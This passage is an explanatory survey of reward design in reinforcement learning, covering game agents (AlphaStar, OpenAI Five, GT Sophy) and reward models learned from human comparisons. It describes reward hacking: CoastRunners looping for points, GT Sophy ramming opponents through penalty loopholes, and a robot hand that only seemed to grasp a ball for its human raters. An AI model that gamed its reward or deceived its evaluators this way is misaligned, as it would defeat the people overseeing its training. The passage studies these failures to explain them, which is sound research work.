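The agent trained without human games was weaker than the easiest built-in player, even though it played against itself and its past versions, so one side could win. Starting from the imitation network made the outcome reward usable, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the rating without the penalty for straying from human play, and much more with it. Using plans from human games added another 140 points, which includes the effects of both giving the agent a plan and rewarding it for following the plan.

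The league's exploiters added 284 points. They had a larger effect on a measure of how well a whole population of agents avoids being exploited, which rose from 6% with main agents alone to 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519 points, close to the 1,540 of agents that also played selected past versions. But the self-play agents forgot how to beat some of their past versions, and won only 46% of their games against the one they did worst against, compared with 71% for the other agents.

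These results support only part of the claim that the outcome reward was enough. It was enough to define the goal, since AlphaStar never trained on the Blizzard score and reinforcement learning still raised its rating from 3,699 to an average of about 6,050, far above what imitation alone had reached. But AlphaStar could not find good strategies from scratch with that reward, at least within 10 billion steps. AlphaGo Zero had shown in 2017 that a Go program could do without human games, but DeepMind argued in its October post that a StarCraft II program would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. The experiment is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since a longer run or better exploration might have changed the result.

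### OpenAI Five and its hand-weighted reward

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. A 45-minute game takes about 20,000 steps. OpenAI reported in 2018 that its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, started with random weights and, unlike AlphaStar, did not learn from human replays. It received rewards for many events during the game.

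*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the reward weights. The team set them at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
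| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, both of which earn reward, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for each kill to keep the total from being too high.

OpenAI adjusted these rewards in three ways. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which made the whole reward zero-sum, like the outcome. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because players become more powerful and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. A hero who collects 1,000 gold at the start earns 6, more than the reward for winning, but after 20 minutes the same gold earns 6 × 0.36, or about 2.2. Finally, a setting called *team spirit* determined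 how much of their rewards the five heroes shared. OpenAI kept it low early in training, so that each hero could learn from its own actions, and raised it towards full sharing later.

OpenAI also ran a smaller experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. The version with intermediate rewards discounted the future so strongly that a win 20 minutes away counted for about a thousandth of its value. The outcome-only version needed much weaker discounting, which left the same win with about 70% of its value. To the researchers' surprise, this version learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on OpenAI's rating scale, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. Berner and colleagues report that it needed far more experience than the version with intermediate rewards.

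In Dota 2, a beginner program learned to play reasonably well from the outcome alone, but the program in DeepMind's StarCraft II experiment did not. The design of the games may partly explain the difference. In Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base and attack it whatever the players do, so a game between bad players can still produce a winner. OpenAI had also written fixed rules for buying items and choosing abilities, so the program had less to learn.

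On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this total includes 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar relied on human knowledge of their games, which OpenAI Five got through the weights of its reward and AlphaStar through recorded human games.

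### Later agents with less computing

Few groups had the hardware to run a league of AlphaStar's size. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild it with less hardware, on which one training period for an exploiter would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to beat the main agent often, so they could not expose many of its weaknesses, and they fell further behind as training went on.

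*Gym-μRTS* (2021) trains agents on a smaller, simpler strategy game than StarCraft II. Its hand-weighted reward gives 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit, and 1 for each worker, each unit of resources and each valid attack. Three combat units therefore earn more than a win. The researchers acknowledge that agents can gain more from the other rewards than from winning, so they also recorded the game's outcome to judge how well the agents played.

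*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), from Google DeepMind, trains agents on a fixed set of human games without playing new ones, a method called *offline* reinforcement learning. The recordings show who won, so the outcome can still serve as reward, but an agent cannot try out an idea that no player in the recordings had. The best agents won 90% of their games against the imitation agent that DeepMind had published with AlphaStar.

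### Language models play StarCraft II

Since 2023 researchers have also had language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play StarCraft II. These models were trained on a great deal of text about strategy but are slow. *Orak* (2025), a collection of game tests, pauses StarCraft II while the model chooses its next action and allows at most 1,000 steps. It rates models against each other by the size of their armies at the end of the match, again a proxy for winning. An earlier test environment, TextStarCraft II, offered only high-level commands and did not cover all three races. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduced an environment with low-level commands and all three races, in which models can also play each other.

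*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the slowness by splitting the work between two models. A fast model called JEV chooses from a list of possible commands in less than half a second, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra draws up a longer plan about once a minute. Without the planner, JEV never saved enough to build a second base and ran out of time against the built-in player at level 2 of 10. With the planner, the system can hide cheaper purchases from JEV until there is enough money for the base. This version won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, two of them at level 7, the highest level at which the built-in player doesn't cheat. It lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent has extra vision. The earlier model GPT-4-Turbo had won 12 of 20 games at level 5. Five games are a small sample, and the researchers improved other parts of the system at the same time as they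 added the planner, so the planner's own contribution is unclear. Neither model was trained on a reward from StarCraft II.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) let language models write a program that then plays without them. The model gets a description of the game and an empty file, runs test games, and revises the program until it decides to stop. It learns from outcomes, but it can also investigate their causes. In one session the program won just before the time limit, after 46,824 of the 48,000 game steps allowed. A reward based only on the outcome would have been +1, the same as for a quick win. The model examined the game and found that the program's army was wandering because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. After the model added a systematic search of the map, the program won the same game in 67% fewer steps.

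The newest models wrote much better programs than their predecessors. Against the built-in player at its elite level, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 59% on average, and three by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games. At the highest level, where the built-in player cheats, Fable 5's programs won no games and Astra's won 16, 5 and 12 of 16.

Both 2026 studies used the game's built-in player as the opponent, so their results are hard to compare with human rankings. In a January 2019 post, DeepMind rated the built-in player's elite level at around gold, the third-lowest of Blizzard's seven leagues. AlphaStar's Protoss network beat that level in 96% of games before receiving any reward.

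## Why most tasks have no such reward: the argument of 2016 to 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that games such as Go and StarCraft II are a special case because they come with a score or a clear winner. Answering emails, writing software and running a business have neither. For these tasks, the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

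Even for these tasks, a suitable reward function exists if the agent can behave as its user wants. Let H be the set of all histories (complete records of what an agent saw and did) in which the agent behaved that way. Every few steps, the function gives the agent a reward if its history so far belongs to H, and nothing otherwise. But nobody can write H down. Tromp and Taylor needed ten short statements to settle who has won any game of Go. Someone who wants help with email can recognise a tactless reply on reading it, but could not list in advance everything that would make a reply tactless.

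Many researchers never have to design a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most report results on established benchmarks, which come with one. In a practical application, however, the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds.

### Seven properties of a game result, tested on a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants to train a program to decide who gets which appointment, how long each one lasts and whom to call when someone cancels. The result of a Go game has seven properties that make it useful for training, and the clinic would have trouble finding a reward with any of them.

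A win covers everything a Go program is supposed to achieve. A clinic that uses a program to book appointments wants short waits, early slots for urgent cases, enough time for difficult ones and doctors who don't burn out. Suppose it rewards the program only for the number of patients seen. Each day, 24 people call with minor complaints that take 10 minutes and 12 with complicated ones that take 30, and the clinic has 360 minutes of doctors' time. The program gets the highest reward by booking all 24 minor complaints and only four complicated ones, 28 patients in total. The queue of complicated cases then grows by eight people a day.

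Rewarding a short average wait has a similar fault. If 90 patients wait two days and 10 wait 60 days, the average is 7.8 days, so this schedule earns more reward than one on which all 100 wait nine days. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write that many systems have to work for every user, not just on average. They also report that the owners of a system are often unclear about what they want to optimise. After training an agent on one measure, the owners discover others they need to protect.

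The clinic could state some of its wishes as limits instead of rewards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe this as a constrained problem,

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^k(\pi)\le V_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K$$

where R is the total reward of a policy π, each C is the total of some cost, and V is the most of that cost that the owner will accept. If the clinic allows the program to turn away at most two complicated cases a day, the best schedule has 10 complicated cases and 6 minor ones. That is only 16 patients, but the program can no longer trade the complicated cases for a higher count. The clinic still has to think of each limit, though, and operators often take safety limits for granted without stating them.

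A program can compute the winner of a Go game from the finished board. A clinic's records at the end of a day show who came and when, but not whether a man with chest pain should have come two days earlier. A doctor might be able to tell by reading the man's notes.

A doctor's judgement is expensive, whereas counting a Go board costs almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million games. If a person had needed one minute to judge each game, the judging would have taken about 55 years without a break. The run lasted only 40 days, so keeping up with its roughly 500 games a minute would have taken about 500 people at any moment, or 1,500 in eight-hour shifts. At 20 dollars an hour, this would have cost nearly 10 million dollars, and DeepMind would have had to pay again for every new run. A large company could perhaps afford that, but a minute is very little time to judge a day of appointments,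 and doctors cost far more than 20 dollars an hour.

No legal move in Go changes how the program counts the board, but the clinic's program writes to the records that supply its reward. If the clinic measures each wait from the moment the program enters a request, the program can shorten the wait by entering the request later. Irpan (2018) repeats a friend's similar story in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. A simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table, and the programmer had defined that point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm learned to knock the table over so that the target landed next to the end of the arm.

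A game produces its result quickly. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in self-play, so a 200-move game produced its reward in about 80 seconds. If the clinic's program books a follow-up too late, the harm may not be discovered until a year and many thousands of bookings later. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the result can take weeks for product recommendations and months for drug treatment.

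The rules of Go are the same in training and in a match, but a clinic may train its program on last year's records and then lose a doctor or enter a flu season. Patients also respond to the program, and more of them will call their problem urgent if doing so gets them an earlier slot.

Finally, losing a practice game harms no one. AlphaGo Zero played its first games almost at random. A program that started by scheduling real patients almost at random would put some people with heart trouble at the back of the queue. Even with a perfect reward, those patients would be at risk during training, and last year's records would still go out of date.

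### A boat race that the agent did not need to finish

When a task has no exact reward, designers usually use a proxy. The best-known example of a proxy failing is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect how well the agent raced and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

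The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The assumption was reasonable for human players, who hit targets while trying to finish, so a high score probably went with a good race. But training moved the agent towards whatever raised the score, including ways of driving that people had never tried, and in those a high score no longer went with a good race.

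CoastRunners did have a usable result, since a program can tell whether a boat has crossed the finishing line. Irpan suggests a reward of +1 for finishing within a set time and 0 otherwise. The boat race therefore shows how a poor proxy can fail even when a better reward is available. The better reward might still have failed, because an agent that never finished in time by chance would have received 0 in every race and learned nothing.

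Writing a summary has no win or loss to serve as the reward. Irpan describes a program that Salesforce researchers trained in 2017 to summarise articles. Its reward came from ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The program got the highest ROUGE score of their models, but its summaries broke up into fragments of one or two words, and the researchers chose a different model. Leike and colleagues make the same complaint about BLEU, a similar measure for translations.

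A proxy for one small part of a task can fail too. In another of Irpan's examples, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the researchers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

### Writing sportsmanship into a reward

The finishing order of a car race doesn't measure how drivers treat each other on the track, which drivers and officials also care about. Sony AI met this problem with its Gran Turismo agent, GT Sophy, after adding a reward for overtaking. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe that reward as symmetric, since the agent gained reward for moving up on a nearby opponent and lost as much when the opponent moved up on it. Driving fast was easier to learn.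 With a reward for progress and penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip, GT Sophy learned within a few hours to get around a circuit. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of a reference group of human players. It trained for at least nine more days, and had driven more than 45,000 hours by the time its laps stopped getting faster.

Races also have rules about contact between cars. Human judges called stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. They accept a little accidental contact and consider the context, such as how a bump affects both cars in the next few moments. The game's software signaled to GT Sophy only that two cars had touched.

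Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the designers' attempts to turn the stewards' judgement into a number. They first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent sometimes became too cautious, braking near other cars or giving way to them. When the designers made the penalty very large, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

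The GT Sophy team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a network to assign blame, but had too few collisions that a person had already judged, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every version left loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents without triggering the penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, GT Sophy raced against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the company that makes Gran Turismo. It pushed them out of the way and blocked them when they tried to pass. The drivers told the team that officials would throw out anyone who drove like that.

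The final reward summed three penalties. The first was a small penalty for any contact. The second applied when the agent ran into the back of another car, and it grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a collision at a difference of 20 km/h drew 16 times the penalty of one at 5 km/h. The third, which the designers used on only one of the three tracks, covered collisions that the agent had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

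In July the agents received two penalties for collisions and one warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. The agents narrowly lost on points. After further improvements, they won a second event in October by 104 points to 52 against four of the world's best players.

The rules that assigned blame were closer to what the stewards do than a flat penalty for any contact, but they produced worse driving. A reward can closely match the designers' intentions for the collisions they considered and still fail, because training leads the agent into others. The flat penalty was unfair to the agent, but it left no way to hit another car without being penalized.

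GT Sophy's conduct toward other drivers depended on its training opponents as well as its reward. Sony AI trained agents against different groups of opponents. Agents that met only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy, while those that met aggressive opponents learned to stay away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Ordinary self-play was also insufficient, because people sometimes brake slightly early before a corner and copies of the agent do not. The agent never learned to expect this mistake, so it could run into the car ahead and take the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, one player's error doesn't bring a penalty on the other.

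### Why an inspired move and an exploit look alike

Leike and colleagues hope for agents that find surprising solutions like AlphaGo's move 37, but not agents that exploit a bug in their simulator. Training reinforces both in the same way. In each case, the program tries an action that people would rarely choose, the return is higher than predicted, and training makes the action more likely, whatever the reason for the high return.

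Discouraging unusual behaviour in general would not solve the problem. AlphaStar's training included a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from human play. Suppose a network that imitates people gives a probability of one in 10,000 both to move 37 and to steering a boat in circles. For a policy that always chooses the unusual action, the divergence is ln 10,000, about 9.2, in both cases. A penalty heavy enough to stop the boat from circling could therefore also stop a Go program from playing move 37.

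The two cases differ only in whether the reward matched the goal. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, so a strange move that led to more wins was an improvement. OpenAI wanted a fast race but rewarded points, so a strange manoeuvre could raise the score without helping the agent race faster. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the goal from a source other than the reward.

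Sometimes even the designer's goal is not precise enough. Irpan describes a circuit that an evolutionary program designed, without reinforcement learning. The circuit worked only if it included a logic gate that connected to nothing. This was a success if the designer needed one working chip, but the circuit might have been worthless if the designer wanted to copy it onto other chips.

### The rival diagnosis

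Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google, agreed that rewards are hard to write, but he called reward hacking the exception. In his experience, an agent more often gets stuck in poor behaviour even though its reward is adequate. His example was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its speed. In one run, it learned to flip onto its back and move forward that way. Irpan guessed that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that pushing hard enough to turn the fall into a flip earned slightly more. By that point, wriggling along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would have earned more, but the agent had stopped trying anything close to it.

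Results also varied from run to run. Irpan trained an agent ten times with identical settings to balance a pendulum, a task whose reward rises smoothly as the pendulum approaches the vertical. Three runs failed, and he considered that normal.

His other main complaint was that agents needed too much practice. In 2017 the most efficient Atari program took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match human scores on the median game. Most people pick up these games in minutes. Standard tasks with simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps. A fast simulator can provide that much practice, but many real systems have no good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems that allow only one decision an hour, or one in several months. At one an hour, 100,000 decisions would take more than 11 years.

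Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. One is an unclear reward, and another includes delayed rewards, but most of the nine would remain even if the reward were perfect. An agent may have to learn from old records, or practise on the only available machine without damaging it. It may be unable to observe the wear in a motor or the mood of a user, and it may have milliseconds to act. A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), presents simulated tasks that include such obstacles and examines how each one affects leading learning methods.

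Work on real robots best supports this diagnosis. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned to pick objects out of a bin. The robot judged each attempt without human help, by checking the position of its gripper and comparing camera images with and without the grasp to see whether it was holding anything. The reward measured exactly what the researchers cared about, which was whether the grasp succeeded. Even so, seven robots had to practise for several months and make more than 500,000 attempts before the system succeeded in 86% of its grasps. Another 28,000 attempts raised this to 96%.

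A simulator can replace much of that practice if it is accurate enough. After training only in simulation, a later version of the grasping system succeeded in 70% of real grasps. After 5,000 real attempts, it succeeded in 91%. Walking was harder to transfer. A four-legged robot learned to walk in simulation within two or three hours, but policies trained this way usually failed on the real machine until the researchers modelled its motors and delays more precisely. Training directly on the robot risked breaking it, because an untrained robot falls repeatedly. These obstacles have become smaller since Irpan wrote. By 2020 the same researchers had a robot that learned to walk from about five minutes of its own movements, using a learned model of how its body responds.

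### Which cases support which diagnosis

Mathewson calls the question of where the reward comes from the "Reward Problem", and the question of how to maximise a given reward efficiently the "RL Problem". If both problems are present, a failure is not clear evidence of either.

CoastRunners, the Salesforce summaries and GT Sophy's collisions support Leike and colleagues' argument. In all three, the program could practice easily, its bad attempts hurt nobody, and it got a high reward. In CoastRunners, a more efficient learner would only have found the lagoon sooner.

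The HalfCheetah robot and the grasping system support Irpan's argument, because their rewards were adequate. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents also support it, because they never learned to win even though their reward was the outcome of the game. They trained in the real game, so the lack of an exact simulator cannot explain their failure. They could not find a winning strategy by exploring, which is closer to Irpan's complaint than to that of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues.

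Irpan's list of what the successes of deep reinforcement learning had in common includes items from both diagnoses. Among them are nearly unlimited practice, self-play, and a reward that an agent can learn from and cannot cheat, such as the result of a two-player game. The best practical uses he could find outside research were two Google projects, one that reduced the power consumption of data centres and one that automated the design of image-recognition systems. A program can measure both power consumption and accuracy, as Leike and colleagues' argument would predict. But practice was probably easy to get in both projects too, so they don't show which condition mattered more.

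In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Ibarz and colleagues give an example of this with reward shaping, in which a robot learns to open a door. Rewarding the robot for moving its gripper closer to the handle speeds up learning. But sometimes the robot has to back away and approach the handle from another angle, and if the added reward is too large, it may never learn to do so.

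Better learning methods could also make a faulty reward more dangerous. Leike and colleagues expect that stronger agents could be more likely to behave in surprising and unwanted ways, but they add that a more competent agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. An exact simulator of the clinic would let an agent practice for millions of days without harming anyone, and would show how long every patient would wait under any schedule, but someone would still have to decide whether seeing 28 patients with mostly minor complaints is better than seeing 16 with mostly complicated ones.

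## Rewards learned from human judgement, 2017 to 2026

A doctor who compared those two schedules could probably say which was better, even without a formula for good scheduling. Since 2017, researchers have turned such judgements into a reward. People compare pairs of results, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model then replaces the hand-written reward function during training, so people need to judge only a small fraction of what the learner does.

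### How a comparison becomes a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way on simulated robots and Atari games. While an agent practised, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour. For each pair, the person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or skipped the pair.

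The reward model gives every step a reward, and the rewards in a clip add up to a total R. The researchers assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Training lowers a loss that adds up, over all comparisons,

$$-\big[\mu_1\ln \hat P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\ln \hat P(2\succ 1)\big]$$

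where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if the person chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie.

Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses clip 1, and about 1.31 if they choose clip 2. In the second case, training changes the weights more, raising the rewards in clip 2 and lowering those in clip 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as with Elo ratings, where a lead of about 174 points also predicts a 73% chance of winning.

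People sometimes choose the worse clip by mistake. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one mistake would produce a loss of 10 and distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Each clip then has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, and no answer can produce a loss above 3.

The learned reward is dense because the model assigns a reward to every step, even though the person judges only whole clips. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

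### A backflip and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues did not know how to write a reward function for a backflip. They themselves compared 900 pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot in less than an hour, and from these comparisons the robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With 800 comparisons, a simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg.

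To test the method, the researchers tried it on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also had a program answer comparisons according to the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes before a success.

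The Atari games were the seven DeepMind had used in 2013. Agents that learned from the program's answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, and did so more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert. They never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout.

With 5,500 human comparisons per game, results were mostly similar or slightly worse. The agent could not get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score with a similar learning method. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car, but people preferred clips in which it made some progress towards overtaking, which amounted to reward shaping. These results are less certain than the others because each comes from a single training run.

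The 5,500 comparisons took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for the computing.

### From video clips to text

Researchers soon used the same method on language models. The policy is then the language model itself, and its actions are the words it writes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a reward model that learned from people's choices among four pieces of text. To keep the language model from drifting too far from ordinary writing, the researchers subtracted a penalty from its reward:

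$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-c\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for text y in reply to prompt x, π is the model in training, ρ is the model before training, and c sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a text 100 times more likely and c is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. Averaged over the texts the model writes, the penalty is c times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from ρ. AlphaStar's training used the same measure to keep its play close to human play.

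*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries, for which ROUGE had proved a poor reward. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The language model was then trained with the reward model's scores as its reward.

In 2022 OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow many kinds of instructions. Researchers call this method, in which the reward model learns from human judgements, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Each response receives one reward at the end, so the reward is about as sparse as the result of a Go game. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that comparisons from the same labelling task were so alike that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when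 the researchers simply shuffled them together. AlphaGo's value network had a similar problem with successive positions from one game.

### More optimisation first helps and then hurts

However long a Go program trains, it is rewarded for winning, which is what its designers want. It may still keep weaknesses, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. A reward model only predicts how people would judge a response, so training favours responses the model scores too highly as well as good ones.

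Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising too far against a learned reward. Asking people for enough comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores, which they called the "gold" reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

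They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The other way was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed the curves

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. It measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method, and the starting policy has a score of zero.

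The numbers below are illustrative, with α at 1 in both columns.

| d | Gold score, best-of-n (β = 0.1) | Gold score, reinforcement learning (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | −20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −60 | −0.6 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β = 5. By d = 10 the whole gain is gone, although the proxy score is still rising. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses, so the decline can be observed in practice only if the curve peaks much earlier. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, which is at about d = 10.3 in this example. With β at 0.1 it would not peak until d was about 8,100, so β values are not directly comparable between the two methods.

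One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the curves closely, and among 30,000 responses to this one, the top response by proxy score had a positive gold score again.

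Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same d.

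Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The proxy overestimates the gold score, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. This overestimation alone therefore can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy will also favour answers so long that the extra length makes them worse.

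AlphaGo Zero's value network also gave imperfect estimates, but the result of each finished game helped correct it. Correcting a reward model requires people to supply more comparisons.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

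All these experiments used a model in place of people, so they leave out the errors that people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human comparisons, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that predicted those comparisons perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

### Limits on drift and fresh comparisons

Because the damage grows with d, one possible remedy is to penalize drift from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping the training early. For a given distance from the original policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer who wants to stop training at the gold score's peak can't locate it from the proxy score, which keeps rising.

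Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the problem more directly. In one of the Pong experiments, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues show a similar result from a 2018 study of Atari games, in which researchers froze the best reward model from an earlier run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's scores rose while the true game score collapsed. If people keep comparing clips as the agent changes, they will see such behaviour and rate it lower.

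The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

With α at 1 and β at 0.3, four rounds move the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 41 and raise the gold score there from 3.1 to 12.4. The formula assumes that every new model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the number of rounds, k, is large.

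### Agents that help people judge

New comparisons are useful only if people can judge what they are comparing. A person can compare two backflips in seconds, but comparing two novels takes days, and few people could compare two designs for a company's computer network. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* for such tasks. A person first trains an agent on a task that is easy to judge. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent on a harder task, the second agent helps judge a third, and so on.

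To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user could have assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could check the results. For an agent that writes research papers, an assistant would check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reported them accurately.

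Leike and colleagues' proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, though they accept that this isn't always so. If the answer to a hard question is just yes or no, checking it may be as hard as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

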